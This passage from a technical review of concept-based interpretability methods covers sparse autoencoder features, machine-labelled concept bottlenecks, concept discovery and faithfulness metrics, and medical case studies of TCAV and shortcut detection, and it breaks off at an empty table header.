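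In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features transfer well to shifted data, using the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They trained classifiers on eight datasets and tested each on 300 examples with a covariate shift. For three datasets they changed the language, and for three others they altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. For the last two, they used existing, more extreme versions of grammar and logical inference tests. Logistic regression on the model's activations generally transferred better than the classifiers built on features.

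One possible reason the features did not remove the problem is that Kantamneni and colleagues selected them by the difference in their average activation between examples with and without the concept. A background shared by the concept examples can therefore influence which features are selected, just as it influences a CAV. For a classifier that detected the phrase "living room", one of the eight strongest features responded to materials used in scientific experiments.

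They partly tested this explanation on three datasets by asking another language model to rank the features by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature instead of all eight raised the AUC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another. On the third, where the task was to identify whether a historical figure was a politician, they concluded that the classifier needed all eight. Irrelevant features therefore explain some of the failures, but the relevant ones may also respond differently to the shifted text.

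### The few tokens that signal a concept

In a concept set for text, the label usually covers a whole sentence or passage, although only part of the text may express the concept. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined scores for individual tokens in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Most tokens labelled with a concept scored no higher than tokens from texts without it. A small group, which they call SuperActivators, scored far higher and reliably indicated the concept.

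Their explanation involves attention, the operation by which a transformer passes information between tokens. They analyse a simplified attention unit that both reads and writes along the concept direction. If token $i$ has score $s_i$, its new score is

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the update. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are proportional to $e^{\gamma s_i s_j}$ and add up to 1, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly they favour high scores. A token with a high score therefore takes more from other tokens with high scores.

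For example, suppose a text has 100 tokens: 98 score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2. With $\lambda = \gamma = 1$, these scores become about 0.03, 1.16 and 2.73. The gap between the two lower scores grows from 1 to 1.13, and the gap between the two higher scores grows from 1 to 1.57. After many such steps, the highest scores become relatively equal again, but Goldberg and colleagues argue that real models have too few layers to reach that point.

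They used this pattern to decide whether a text contains a concept, by checking whether the text's highest token score exceeds a threshold. The table compares this rule with other ways of reading the same concept vectors in a Llama model, and with asking the model directly. It reports F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences found. A perfect score is 1.

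| Dataset | Last token | Average of tokens | Whole-text marker | Asking the model | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE (argumentative essays) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5 to 10% of the tokens labelled with the concept exceeded the threshold. Lower thresholds let in too many tokens from other texts. Reading the vectors at the last token, as many studies of truth do, gave the worst results on two of the three datasets and nearly the worst on the third. That comparison may not apply to short statements, where the last token comes after everything needed to judge whether the statement is true.

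The choice of token can also create a mismatch, because a direction fitted on one kind of token may not suit another, even in the same text. SuperActivators may share a weakness that the BERT experiment exposed, since both rely on the highest scores along a direction. Goldberg and colleagues chose their thresholds using labelled examples from the dataset they were testing. A threshold that picks out joy in one dataset could pick out something else in another, and checking this would require a transfer test across datasets.

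## Taking concepts from the network's own data

An analyst can avoid a mismatched concept set by taking the example pictures from the network's training data or the target data. These pictures rarely have concept labels, so researchers have another model label them or use an algorithm to find recurring patterns in the activations, which people then name.

### Labels from another model

A label-free concept bottleneck is a post-hoc bottleneck model that usually gets its labels from CLIP. A language model such as GPT-3 first suggests concepts for the classes, for instance "yellow beak" for a species of bird. CLIP then turns each picture and each concept name into a list of numbers, and its training has made the lists similar when picture and text match. The label of picture $x$ for concept $k$ is the similarity

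$$\tilde c_k(x) = \cos\big(e_V(x),\, e_T(t_k)\big),$$

where $e_V$ encodes pictures, $e_T$ encodes text and $t_k$ is the concept's name. One variant standardises the numbers in both lists and cubes them before comparing. An entry of 2 becomes 8 and an entry of 0.5 becomes 0.125, so weak matches count for little. The concept layer learns to predict these labels from the frozen network's own activations.

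A vision-language-guided bottleneck instead gets its concept labels from an object detector, such as Grounding DINO, which searches a picture for whatever a phrase describes, draws a box around each match and gives it a confidence score. The label is 1 if at least one box for the concept scores above a chosen threshold, and 0 otherwise. Another approach asks a vision-language model whether the concept is in the picture and uses the probability of "yes" as the label.

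With any of these labels, the concept layer can learn from the target pictures, so there is no covariate shift between the concept examples and the target data, but the labels may be wrong.

### When label errors cancel

Schmalwasser and colleagues worked out which errors matter. Let $c^*_k(x)$ be the true label, $\tilde c_k(x)$ the machine's label, and $\hat c_k(x)$ what the concept layer predicts after training on the machine's labels. Training adjusts the weight between neuron $j$ and concept $k$ until a small change no longer reduces the error. For the usual linear and logistic models, this happens when

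$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c_k(x) - \tilde c_k(x))\, f_j(x)\big] = 0 ,$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the neuron's activation. Training on the true labels would stop at the same weights only if the equation also held with $c^*_k$ in place of $\tilde c_k$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves the condition

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c_k(x) - c^*_k(x))\, f_j(x)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } j \text{ and } k .$$

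The first bracket is the label error. The condition holds if there are no errors or if the errors are not systematically related to the activations. The paper's example of a harmful error is a labeller that reports a boat whenever it detects the texture of water. The network's activations also reflect water, so the concept layer learns to treat water as evidence of a boat.

Systematic labelling errors can change what a concept vector represents. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 for a boat and another outputs 1 for water, and that boats and water each appear in half of the pictures, independently. With true labels, a linear regression for "boat" gives the two neurons weights of 1 and 0. If the labeller marks a boat in every picture that contains a boat or water, the weights become 0.5 and 0.5. The vector then represents water as much as boats, and adding more pictures labelled the same way would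 not change it.

Now suppose the labeller knows nothing about water but mislabels a random 25% of pictures. The average label is 0.75 for pictures with a boat and 0.25 for those without, whether or not there is water. The weights are 0.5 and 0, so the vector is half as long but points in the right direction, and a threshold of 0.5 still separates the pictures correctly. Strictly speaking, these errors don't meet the condition. They are related to the boat neuron, because they can only remove the label from pictures with boats and only add it to pictures without them, but they don't bring in any other concept.

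### Machine labels for coloured shapes

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested machine labels on Elements, using the single-object task they had used for hand-labelled concept sets. They trained label-free bottlenecks with labels from CLIP and from DINOv3, a newer image model, and a vision-language-guided bottleneck with labels from Grounding DINO. The bottleneck with 25% random errors in otherwise correct labels serves as a comparison. The table shows how often each concept layer was right about a concept, and how often applying the correct rule to the concept scores identified the object.

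| Source of labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 0.04 |

The first row fits the theory. Its concept layer matched only 75% of the labels it was trained on but 98% of the true ones, so it had learned the concepts despite the label errors. The layer trained on CLIP's labels matched 79% of those labels but only 56% of the true ones. As with the hand-labelled concept sets, the accuracy of a final classifier trained on the scores did not reveal these differences, since it was at least 99% in every case.

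The two measures give conflicting results for the labellers. CLIP and DINOv3 score below the 0.70 that would come from labelling every concept "absent", yet the rule can still use their scores fairly often. As with the uniform set, this is probably partly due to a misplaced threshold, since similarity scores have no natural boundary between present and absent.

Grounding DINO shows the opposite pattern. Its concept accuracy is the best of the three, but the rule does hardly better than a guess among 36 classes. Schmalwasser and colleagues note that it labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but had difficulty detecting concepts in general. A detector that misses most concepts can still have high concept accuracy when "absent" is usually the correct label, whereas the rule is correct only when colour, shape and texture are all right. This cannot be the whole explanation, because someone who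 recognised only triangles and blue, and guessed everything else, would get the colour right two thirds of the time, the shape half the time and the texture a third of the time. They would therefore classify 11% of objects correctly, well above the rule's 4%. The paper does not explain the difference.

The bottleneck trained on labels with random errors has a near-zero cosine, and so do those trained on labels from the three machine labellers, whose average cosines lie between 0.02 and 0.05. The theory does not predict such low values, since random errors left the direction unchanged in the boat example. The low cosines appear with both good and bad labels, so they may come from the way these bottlenecks are trained. Training a bottleneck on perfect labels would test this, but the paper does not report doing so or explain the low cosines.

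### Measuring the errors

One diagnostic based on this condition is the correlation between a labeller's errors and each neuron's activation. On Elements, its average size was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer Grounding DINO by this criterion, although its concepts did worst under the correct rule. It would be unwise to choose a labeller by this number alone, because the three values are very close, an average over neurons can hide a few strong correlations, and a correlation doesn't reflect the size of the errors, which the researchers measure separately.

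Elements is also an unfair test in one respect, because CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO learned mostly from natural images. Schmalwasser and colleagues blame this for Grounding DINO's trouble with geometric shapes on a white background. The concept examples matched the target network's data exactly, but not what the labeller had been trained to recognise. A labeller may do much better on ordinary photographs but fail again on X-rays or satellite images.

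They therefore repeated the measurement with 50 concepts from the bird collection CUB, treating human annotations as correct. The errors of all three labellers again had statistically significant correlations with the activations, while random errors in 40% of the labels correlated no more than expected by chance. Machine errors are therefore systematic on real photographs too. How much these errors distort the concepts is still unclear, because a weak correlation can be significant in a large collection and the paper doesn't test the resulting bird concepts under a correct rule.

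Unlike the domain discriminator, this diagnostic needs true concept labels for target pictures, so an analyst would have to check a sample by hand. In a sample of 400 pictures, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.05 in either direction, so the analyst would find strong systematic errors but could miss subtle ones.

*ConEx* tries to make machine labels more precise by applying them to parts of a picture. A language model proposes attributes for a class, and GroundedSAM, a segmentation model that takes text prompts, outlines each one in the class's pictures. ConEx keeps a concept if it appears in enough pictures and the outlines together cover enough of the object. It then computes the CAV from the outlined regions with the rest of the picture masked out, which keeps much of the background out of the vector. But a concept can pass both checks with the wrong name. If GroundedSAM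 consistently outlined the whole head when prompted for a beak, the outlines would still be frequent and lie on the bird.

### Finding concepts without labels

Automatic concept discovery starts from the activations and needs no list of concepts. One reason to prefer it is that an analyst's list may leave out something important. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives another, warning that concept data suggested by people may encode confirmation bias, since an analyst who supplies only "stripes" can learn only about stripes.

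An early method, ACE, cuts pictures of a class into segments of several sizes and runs each segment through the network. It then groups segments that produce similar activations. If one group contains mostly wheels, a person might name it "wheel".

Other methods factorise the activations. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few shared parts, with no negative numbers in the parts or the weights. For example, if the parts are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$, the activation $(2, 1, 3)$ is twice the first plus once the second. Each part serves as a concept vector, and its weight measures how much of the concept the picture contains. ICE and CRAFT work this way. CDISCO uses the singular value decomposition, which allows negative numbers, and MCD represents each concept by several directions. Sparse autoencoders are also factorisation methods.

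### How complete is a set of concepts?

Each discovered concept may be important and the set may still leave out most of what the network uses. Yeh and colleagues therefore defined a completeness score. They first calculate how strongly each part of a picture matches each concept vector, and set weak matches to zero. A small additional network learns to turn these concept scores back into an activation, and the original network's later layers predict a class from it. With $A_{\text{con}}$ for the highest accuracy that can be reached this way, $A_{\text{net}}$ for the original accuracy and $A_{\text{rand}}$ for guessing, the score is

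$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{con}} - A_{\text{rand}}}{A_{\text{net}} - A_{\text{rand}}} .$$

If the network is 90% accurate, guessing is 10% accurate and predictions from the concept scores are at most 70% accurate, the completeness is $0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75$.

"On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks" shows why a set of concepts has to be scored as a whole, using the example of a network that answers "yes" when an odd number of concepts is present. With two concepts, each present in half of the inputs, knowing only one gives no better accuracy than guessing, so each concept alone has a completeness of 0, while the two together have a completeness of 1. The paper divides this score between the concepts using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages what each concept adds over every order in which the concepts could join the set. In this example, the concept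 that joins first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each receives 0.5. The paper also points out that TCAV might miss both concepts, because it relies on a derivative, which assumes a roughly linear effect.

The discovery method of Yeh and colleagues searches for vectors with high completeness. It also rewards each vector for lying close to a group of similar image patches and far from the other vectors, because completeness does not measure whether the vectors are meaningful. They suggest that if a set is complete but makes no sense to people, the network may rely on things that are hard to explain. A less interesting possibility is that the additional network simply recovers the activation, as it could from random projections.

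### A test with random concepts

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, make a similar objection to how researchers have evaluated concept discovery. A reader of an explanation sees some concepts and a number for the importance of each. If it takes a network with a million learned parameters to get from these to the prediction, the explanation leaves out the hard part of how the prediction is made. Earlier measures that use such a network also ignore the importances, so an explanation with wrong importances scores no worse.

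Other measures delete the most important concepts and record how much the prediction worsens. Kumar and Ahuja reject these too, because greying out pixels or setting a concept to zero may not remove the concept cleanly and may create an input unlike any the network has processed. A drop in accuracy could then come from the unusual input.

Their own measure, SURF (short for "surrogate faithfulness"), uses only a weighted sum. For class $i$, with concept scores $p_{i,k}$ and importances $\alpha_{i,k}$, the predicted logit is

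$$\hat y_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k} .$$

The choice follows from how the last layer of an ordinary classifier works. That layer computes each logit as the dot product of the activation and a weight vector, plus a constant. The weight vector's direction can serve as a concept, and its length as that concept's importance. The last layer is therefore already an explanation of this form, with one concept per class.

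SURF compares the explanation's output with the network's in two ways. One is the average difference in the logits. The other is half the sum of the absolute differences in the class probabilities, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. If the network gives "chair" a probability of 0.9 and "lamp" 0.1, while the explanation gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the second measure is 0.3.

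Nobody knows the true faithfulness of a real explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations whose order of faithfulness is clear. The first consists of the last layer's weights and is exact. The second keeps the directions but has random importances, and the third is entirely random. A sound measure should give the first the smallest error and the third the largest. The table shows the probability distance for a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object.

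| Way of getting from concepts to outputs | Exact | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (SURF) | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| Reconstructed activation (used with ICE) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| Learned network (used for completeness) | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

The reconstruction cannot detect random importances because it does not use importances. The learned network gives the random explanation a much higher score than the exact one. The check favors SURF, since the exact explanation is written in the form SURF requires, but a measure that scores random concepts higher than exact ones has a serious fault under any definition.

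### Which discovered concepts reproduce the network

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to evaluate seven discovery methods, with five concepts per class. The last row of the table repeats the random explanation from their check, which used the same classifier but only one concept per class.

| Method | Probability distance | Average logit error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
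| HU-MCD (MCD with segmented pictures) | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| C-SHAP (the method of Yeh and colleagues) | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |
| Random concepts | 0.883 | 3.17 | 1.3% |

Four of the seven methods have larger logit errors than random concepts. ICE chooses the same top class as the network almost every time, but its probabilities are far off, so agreement on the top class is a poor guide to the rest of the output. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Sparse autoencoders come closest in this comparison, though their distance rises to 0.567 for VGG11, an older image classifier. For a network that estimates age from face photographs, the autoencoder's explanation differs from the network's answer by 3.67 years on average.

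As more concepts are added, MCD and HU-MCD improve steadily before levelling off, but CDISCO, CRAFT, C-SHAP and ICE barely improve or get worse.

One cause Kumar and Ahuja propose is a mismatch within the network's own data. Most of the methods look for the concepts of a class only in pictures of that class. But to reproduce the full output for a picture of a chair, the explanation must also calculate a score for "lamp", using concepts found only in pictures of lamps. Taking examples from the training distribution is therefore not enough, because each concept comes from a narrow part of it. Sparse autoencoders learn from all classes together, which may help explain why they do better than the other methods. C-SHAP also learns from all classes together and still fails, so the mismatch cannot be the only cause.

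Some methods also score worse because the test uses their importances in a way their designers did not intend. ICE takes its importances from TCAV, which at the last hidden layer can only return 0 or 1 for each concept, and these values were not meant as weights in a sum that yields a logit. Still, a reader who sees a concept with a high importance may assume that it adds a lot to the logit, so the benchmark is good evidence against reading these explanations as a calculation. It is weaker evidence that the concept vectors themselves are wrong. It also covers only the last layer, where a weighted sum is the correct form. In earlier layers the path to the output is nonlinear, so SURF does not apply.

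### Names for discovered concepts

A discovery method finds directions but does not name them. To name a direction, a person or a vision-language model looks at the pictures that score highest on it and describes what they have in common. These pictures serve as a concept set chosen after the vector is found, and their source matters here too. A name based on one dataset may not fit another, as with the BERT neuron that showed a different pattern in each text collection.

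SURF cannot detect such a failure because it does not use the concepts' names, so swapping the labels "wheel" and "grass" would leave every score in the benchmark unchanged. Machine labels have the reverse weakness, since the name comes first and the vector may not fit it. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested vectors against true concepts, whereas Kumar and Ahuja tested them against the network's outputs, so the two sets of results do not show which approach works better.

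In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) tested feature names on unfamiliar images. They trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of a vision transformer, using the ImageNet pictures that the transformer had learned from. GPT-5.5 named each feature with a short description, such as "white and brown dogs", based on the training pictures that activated the feature most strongly. It then judged whether the names of an image's most active features could apply to that image. The test covered 200 familiar images, 200 of unfamiliar subjects and 200 with a covariate shift, such as artificial corruption or an unusual style.

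The names agreed with familiar images more often than with either kind of unfamiliar image, and the gap was larger in later layers. The judge had instructions to reject a name only if it clearly did not fit, so the rejections were not borderline cases. But the same model wrote and judged the names, so any blind spot it has would affect both steps. Karmacharya and colleagues also caution that a disagreement in a late layer may originate in an earlier one.

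The autoencoder itself may cause some of the disagreement. It keeps a fixed number of features active for every image, either 128 or 384 out of 2,048 depending on the layer. One of the unfamiliar collections consists of medical images from COVID-19 patients, and the autoencoder has to represent each of them with that many features learned from everyday photographs, even if none is suitable. A wrong name for such an image therefore does not show that the transformer has mistaken it for an everyday object.

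An analyst who wants to use the feature names on new data can repeat the naming step by collecting the new pictures that activate each feature most strongly and checking whether the old description still fits. If it doesn't, the feature needs a different name for those pictures, or it may have no clear meaning on them.

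## Use in medicine and in the search for shortcuts

Doctors diagnose many diseases from lists of named signs, so medicine is a natural place to try concept-based explanations. A hospital could check whether a network responds to the signs its specialists look for. It could also check for a shortcut, a feature such as a ruler or a watermark that predicts the label in the available data but is unrelated to the disease.

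### Retinal photographs and doctors' criteria

In the paper that introduced TCAV, Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can threaten sight, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form). Doctors assign them by looking for signs such as microaneurysms and laser treatment scars, and Kim and colleagues used these signs as the concepts. They used relative CAVs, which contrast a concept with other concepts rather than with random pictures. They do not say in the paper where the example pictures came from.

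For grade 4, the signs that doctors associate with that grade had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, microaneurysms scored high, as expected, but so did HMA, a sign more typical of grade 2. The network often graded grade 1 cases as grade 2. Kim and colleagues considered this error consistent with the high HMA score, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight for grade 1.

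A high TCAV score for HMA at grade 1 means that a step towards HMA raises the network's output for grade 1, which on its own would make the network choose grade 1 more often. The step would make the network mistake grade 1 for grade 2 only if it raised the output for grade 2 even more. TCAV scores do not compare classes, so the high score alone does not explain the error. The HMA vector may also partly represent microaneurysms if the two signs tend to occur in the same eyes.

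Agreement with doctors is weak evidence too. Laser scars show that someone has already treated the eye, so a network that relied on them would match the doctors' criteria but be of little use for untreated patients. The case shows that a specialist can read TCAV scores and form a suspicion worth testing. One test would be to edit the HMA out of some photographs and see whether the grades change.

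### Skin lesions from different hospitals

In *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues examined whether explanations change when a network processes pictures from another hospital. They trained 48 networks to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles, using 16 designs and three collections of skin photographs (BCN20000, HAM10000 and MSK). They took eight concepts from a dermatologists' checklist. Three, such as regular streaks, suggest a harmless mole, and the other five, such as a blue-whitish veil, suggest melanoma.

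The concept examples came from a fourth collection, the Seven-Point Criteria Evaluation Database, regardless of which collection a network had learned from. The comparison pictures came from the same database, so general differences between collections did not affect the comparison. For each concept and network, the researchers trained 20 classifiers on different samples, all at one layer. On held-out pictures from the database, these classifiers had an average F1 of 0.705, compared with about 0.51 for classifiers trained on random labels.

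They then calculated TCAV scores on each of the three collections and combined them into a "concept detection score". If a concept counts against a class on the checklist, they replaced its TCAV score $s$ with $1-s$. The combined score is the average over concepts and draws, so it is 1 when the network's use of the concepts completely matches the checklist. Despite its name, the score measures agreement with dermatologists, not how well the network detects concepts.

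Changing the collection made little difference. For networks trained on the same data, the median score changed by 0.022 on average and by 0.054 at most. Scores for individual networks changed more, by up to 0.238. Schwinghammer and colleagues conclude that TCAV can be used on pictures from new hospitals without extra effort.

That conclusion is too strong. The researchers changed only the pictures at which they calculated the gradients and kept the same concept vectors, so the experiment cannot show whether concept examples from another database would have led to a different explanation. The choice of layer also favours stability, because the layer came directly after the last convolutional layer, close to the point where the gradient is the same for every picture and changing the collection of pictures could not affect the score. Averaging may hide further changes, since a rise in one concept's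 score can cancel a fall in another's.

Schwinghammer and colleagues point out that a network's predictions often become much less accurate on data from another source. Even real stability would therefore have a drawback, because an explanation that stays the same while errors increase gives the hospital no warning. The study is large, with 48 networks, but it does not test the source of the concept examples. A domain discriminator could have compared the database with the three collections.

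### Heart rhythms and retrained networks

In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* (August 2026), Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues took the concept examples from the network's own data. They trained the network to detect atrial fibrillation (AF), a disorder in which the heart beats irregularly, from ten-second windows of electrocardiograms. They used 84 recordings of about a day each. The network had an AUC of 0.976 on patients outside the training set.

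Jennah and colleagues tested three concepts: irregular timing between heartbeats, the share of ectopic (abnormal) beats, and the distance in time to a change of rhythm. They used the dataset's existing annotations to determine which windows showed each concept. The concept set and the comparison set each contained up to 300 windows from the training and validation recordings. For every concept and layer, they repeated the analysis with 200 draws and compared the scores with those from randomly labelled windows.

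Because AF makes the heartbeat irregular, a concept set for irregular timing contains many AF windows, and the resulting vector might simply separate AF from other rhythms. To prevent this, the researchers also built the vectors from non-AF windows alone, much as Delzer and Bender take both sets from one class. They then trained four more networks, varying the random starting weights and the order of training examples, and repeated this controlled analysis on each.

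In the table, a plus means that the concept counts significantly in favour of AF, and a minus means that it counts significantly against AF. The last column gives the number of networks, out of five, with a significant result in each direction.

| Concept | Layer | All windows | Non-AF windows only | Five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | + | + | 5 plus |
| Irregular timing | Middle | − | − | 2 plus, 2 minus |
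| Irregular timing | Final | − | + | 3 plus |
| Ectopic beats | Early | + | + | 5 plus |
| Ectopic beats | Middle | − | − | 3 plus, 2 minus |
| Ectopic beats | Final | not significant | + | 4 plus |
| Distance to rhythm change | Early | + | + | 2 plus, 3 minus |
| Distance to rhythm change | Middle | + | not significant | 4 minus |
| Distance to rhythm change | Final | − | − | 2 plus, 2 minus |

The control changed three of the nine results, reversing the direction of one. The controlled version is not necessarily correct, because irregular timing in a window without AF may have other causes, such as ectopic beats, so the control may also change what the concept means. If the explanation is meant to cover AF windows, the examples now come from a different part of the data.

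Retraining had a larger effect. Four of the nine results were significant in opposite directions in different networks. Jennah and colleagues count three others as replicated, but one of them, distance to a rhythm change in the middle layer, was not significant in their original network. Their rule requires significance in all five networks, so only two results replicated, both in the early layer.

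Two networks can reach similar answers in different ways, so a reversal does not prove that the original explanation was wrong. A hospital that uses only the original network needs an explanation of that network. But the reversals rule out a general claim about how networks of this design treat ectopic beats.

With 200 draws, even a small effect can also be statistically significant. If TCAV scores vary between draws with a standard deviation of 0.3, a difference of about 0.06 between two averages is significant at the usual 5% level. Some of the reversals may therefore involve small effects.

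The study covers one network design, one dataset and five training runs. Jennah and colleagues acknowledge that this is enough to show that explanations can reverse, but not how often they do. The study still checks more than the two earlier ones they compare it with, by Brenner and colleagues (2024) on recordings of brain activity and by Lee and colleagues (2025) on electrocardiograms. According to Jennah and colleagues, each of those used hand-picked examples and tested a single trained network. The heart-rhythm study is also useful for judging the advice about training data, because its examples followed that advice closely, yet most of the results were unstable.

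### Shortcuts nobody thought to test

In all three medical cases, the researchers knew which concepts to test. An engineer who receives a finished network may not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would reveal such a shortcut.

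They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs, and altered the training pictures of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added a hospital tag to pictures of children before puberty. Other versions had a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network used the shortcut, they added the same feature to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these pictures then switched to the altered class, they counted the network as relying on the shortcut. In a normal network, fewer than 10% switched for any of the features.

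TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but even then it was less effective at detecting the blur. The researchers then imitated an engineer who suspects no shortcut and tests only clinical concepts. The scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between networks with and without a shortcut. This does not prove that the scores were the same, but it would give the engineer no reason to look further.

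TCAV was less prone to false alarms than heat maps, which often highlighted the added feature even in networks that did not use it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

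| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the network with the shortcut. But among people who had TCAV, the warning also lowered the median rating of the normal network, and the two networks' medians were one point apart with or without the warning. TCAV may therefore also have helped people who had no warning, though not enough for them to reject the faulty network. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show whether it did.

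*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a measure for comparing different types of explanation on this task. TCAV, however, scores only the concepts that someone supplies, so it will not score the tag if the engineer never thinks to collect examples of it.

### Finding and correcting shortcuts

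In a reproducibility study from April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested methods for finding and correcting shortcuts. To find shortcuts, they used SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which groups the heat maps of many pictures by similarity. If one group highlights a watermark and another highlights the mouth, the network probably has two ways of recognising a smile. A person inspects the groups and decides which reflect a shortcut.

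The researchers deliberately made the task hard. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 pictures for training and validation. In the symmetric versions, 98% of one class had the shortcut feature and 98% of the other class lacked it. SpRAy found nearly all the correct groups when the shortcut was background brightness in simple drawings of squares, but it produced usable groups for only five of the nine dataset versions.

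In the test with smiling faces and a watermark, SpRAy flagged 30 unsmiling faces as having the bold watermark, but only six had it. In photographs of people with and without blond hair, it often grouped the pictures by background colour instead of gender, the intended shortcut. In microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases, it picked out a black bar that appeared in only one class. These may have been real shortcuts that nobody had planned, but the study had no labels to check them against. Delzer and Bender also doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have obtained even the usable groups.

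Two of the correction methods use a CAV for the shortcut. P-ClArC adds a layer that resets every activation's component along the CAV, and then usually trains the later layers a little further. RR-ClArC leaves the structure of the network alone and adds a penalty during further training. In its simplest form, the quantity to minimise is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v\big)^2 ,$$

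where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification error, $v$ is the CAV and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term in brackets is the sensitivity that TCAV measures, so training makes the network less sensitive to the concept. If $v$ is inaccurate, the network may become insensitive to $v$ and still use the shortcut through another direction. A TCAV test with the same vector would then wrongly suggest that the correction had worked.

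A third method, CFKD (counterfactual knowledge distillation), needs no CAV. It alters pictures just enough to change the network's answer. An expert, or in this study a network trained on balanced data, identifies the altered pictures whose true class has not changed. CFKD then adds these to the training data with the correct label.

The table shows accuracy averaged equally over four groups (each of the two classes, with and without the shortcut) when the methods had correct shortcut labels. The first four rows use the symmetric versions. The last column gives the better result of two methods that adjust the training without using explanations.

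| Task | Shortcut | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD | No explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% | 61.3% |
| Smiling | Watermark | 51.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% | 57.5% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% | 73.1% |
| Breast cancer metastases | Hospital's colour cast | 55.3% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% | 72.6% |
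| Ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 72.5% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% | 82.7% |

The results support earlier claims that RR-ClArC usually corrects more than P-ClArC and that pattern CAVs usually work better than CAVs from a support vector machine. They also show that RR-ClArC is fragile. With shortcut labels from SpRAy, it lowered the accuracy for follicles from 72.5% to 68.8%, whereas P-ClArC improved every network for which SpRAy produced usable labels.

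These gains are indirect evidence that the CAVs at least partly captured the shortcuts. They do not measure how accurate the vectors were, because both methods also involved further training and the researchers used group labels to choose the best of many settings.

The concept and comparison pictures all came from a single class in the network's training data. Delzer and Bender state that this choice assumes both sets are representative of that class. In the symmetric versions, one of the two sets had only eight pictures, which makes the assumption doubtful even though the pictures came from the training data.

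Suppose half the faces in a class have some unrelated trait, such as an open mouth. If eight faces are chosen at random, there is a 7% chance that at least seven of them all have the trait or all lack it. With 20 such independent traits, the chance that at least one is this unevenly distributed is 77%. The CAV would then partly represent that trait.

It was also hard to choose a layer because the validation data contained only two pictures from each of the rarest groups. In one version of the blond-hair task, the layer after the first convolution worked best on the validation pictures, but a later layer worked best on the test pictures.

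### What a careful user reports

The medical cases suggest six things to report with a concept-based explanation. The table shows what each study did and whether researchers have tested the check or only have reasons to recommend it.

| What to report | Retinopathy | Skin lesions | Heart rhythm | Status of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
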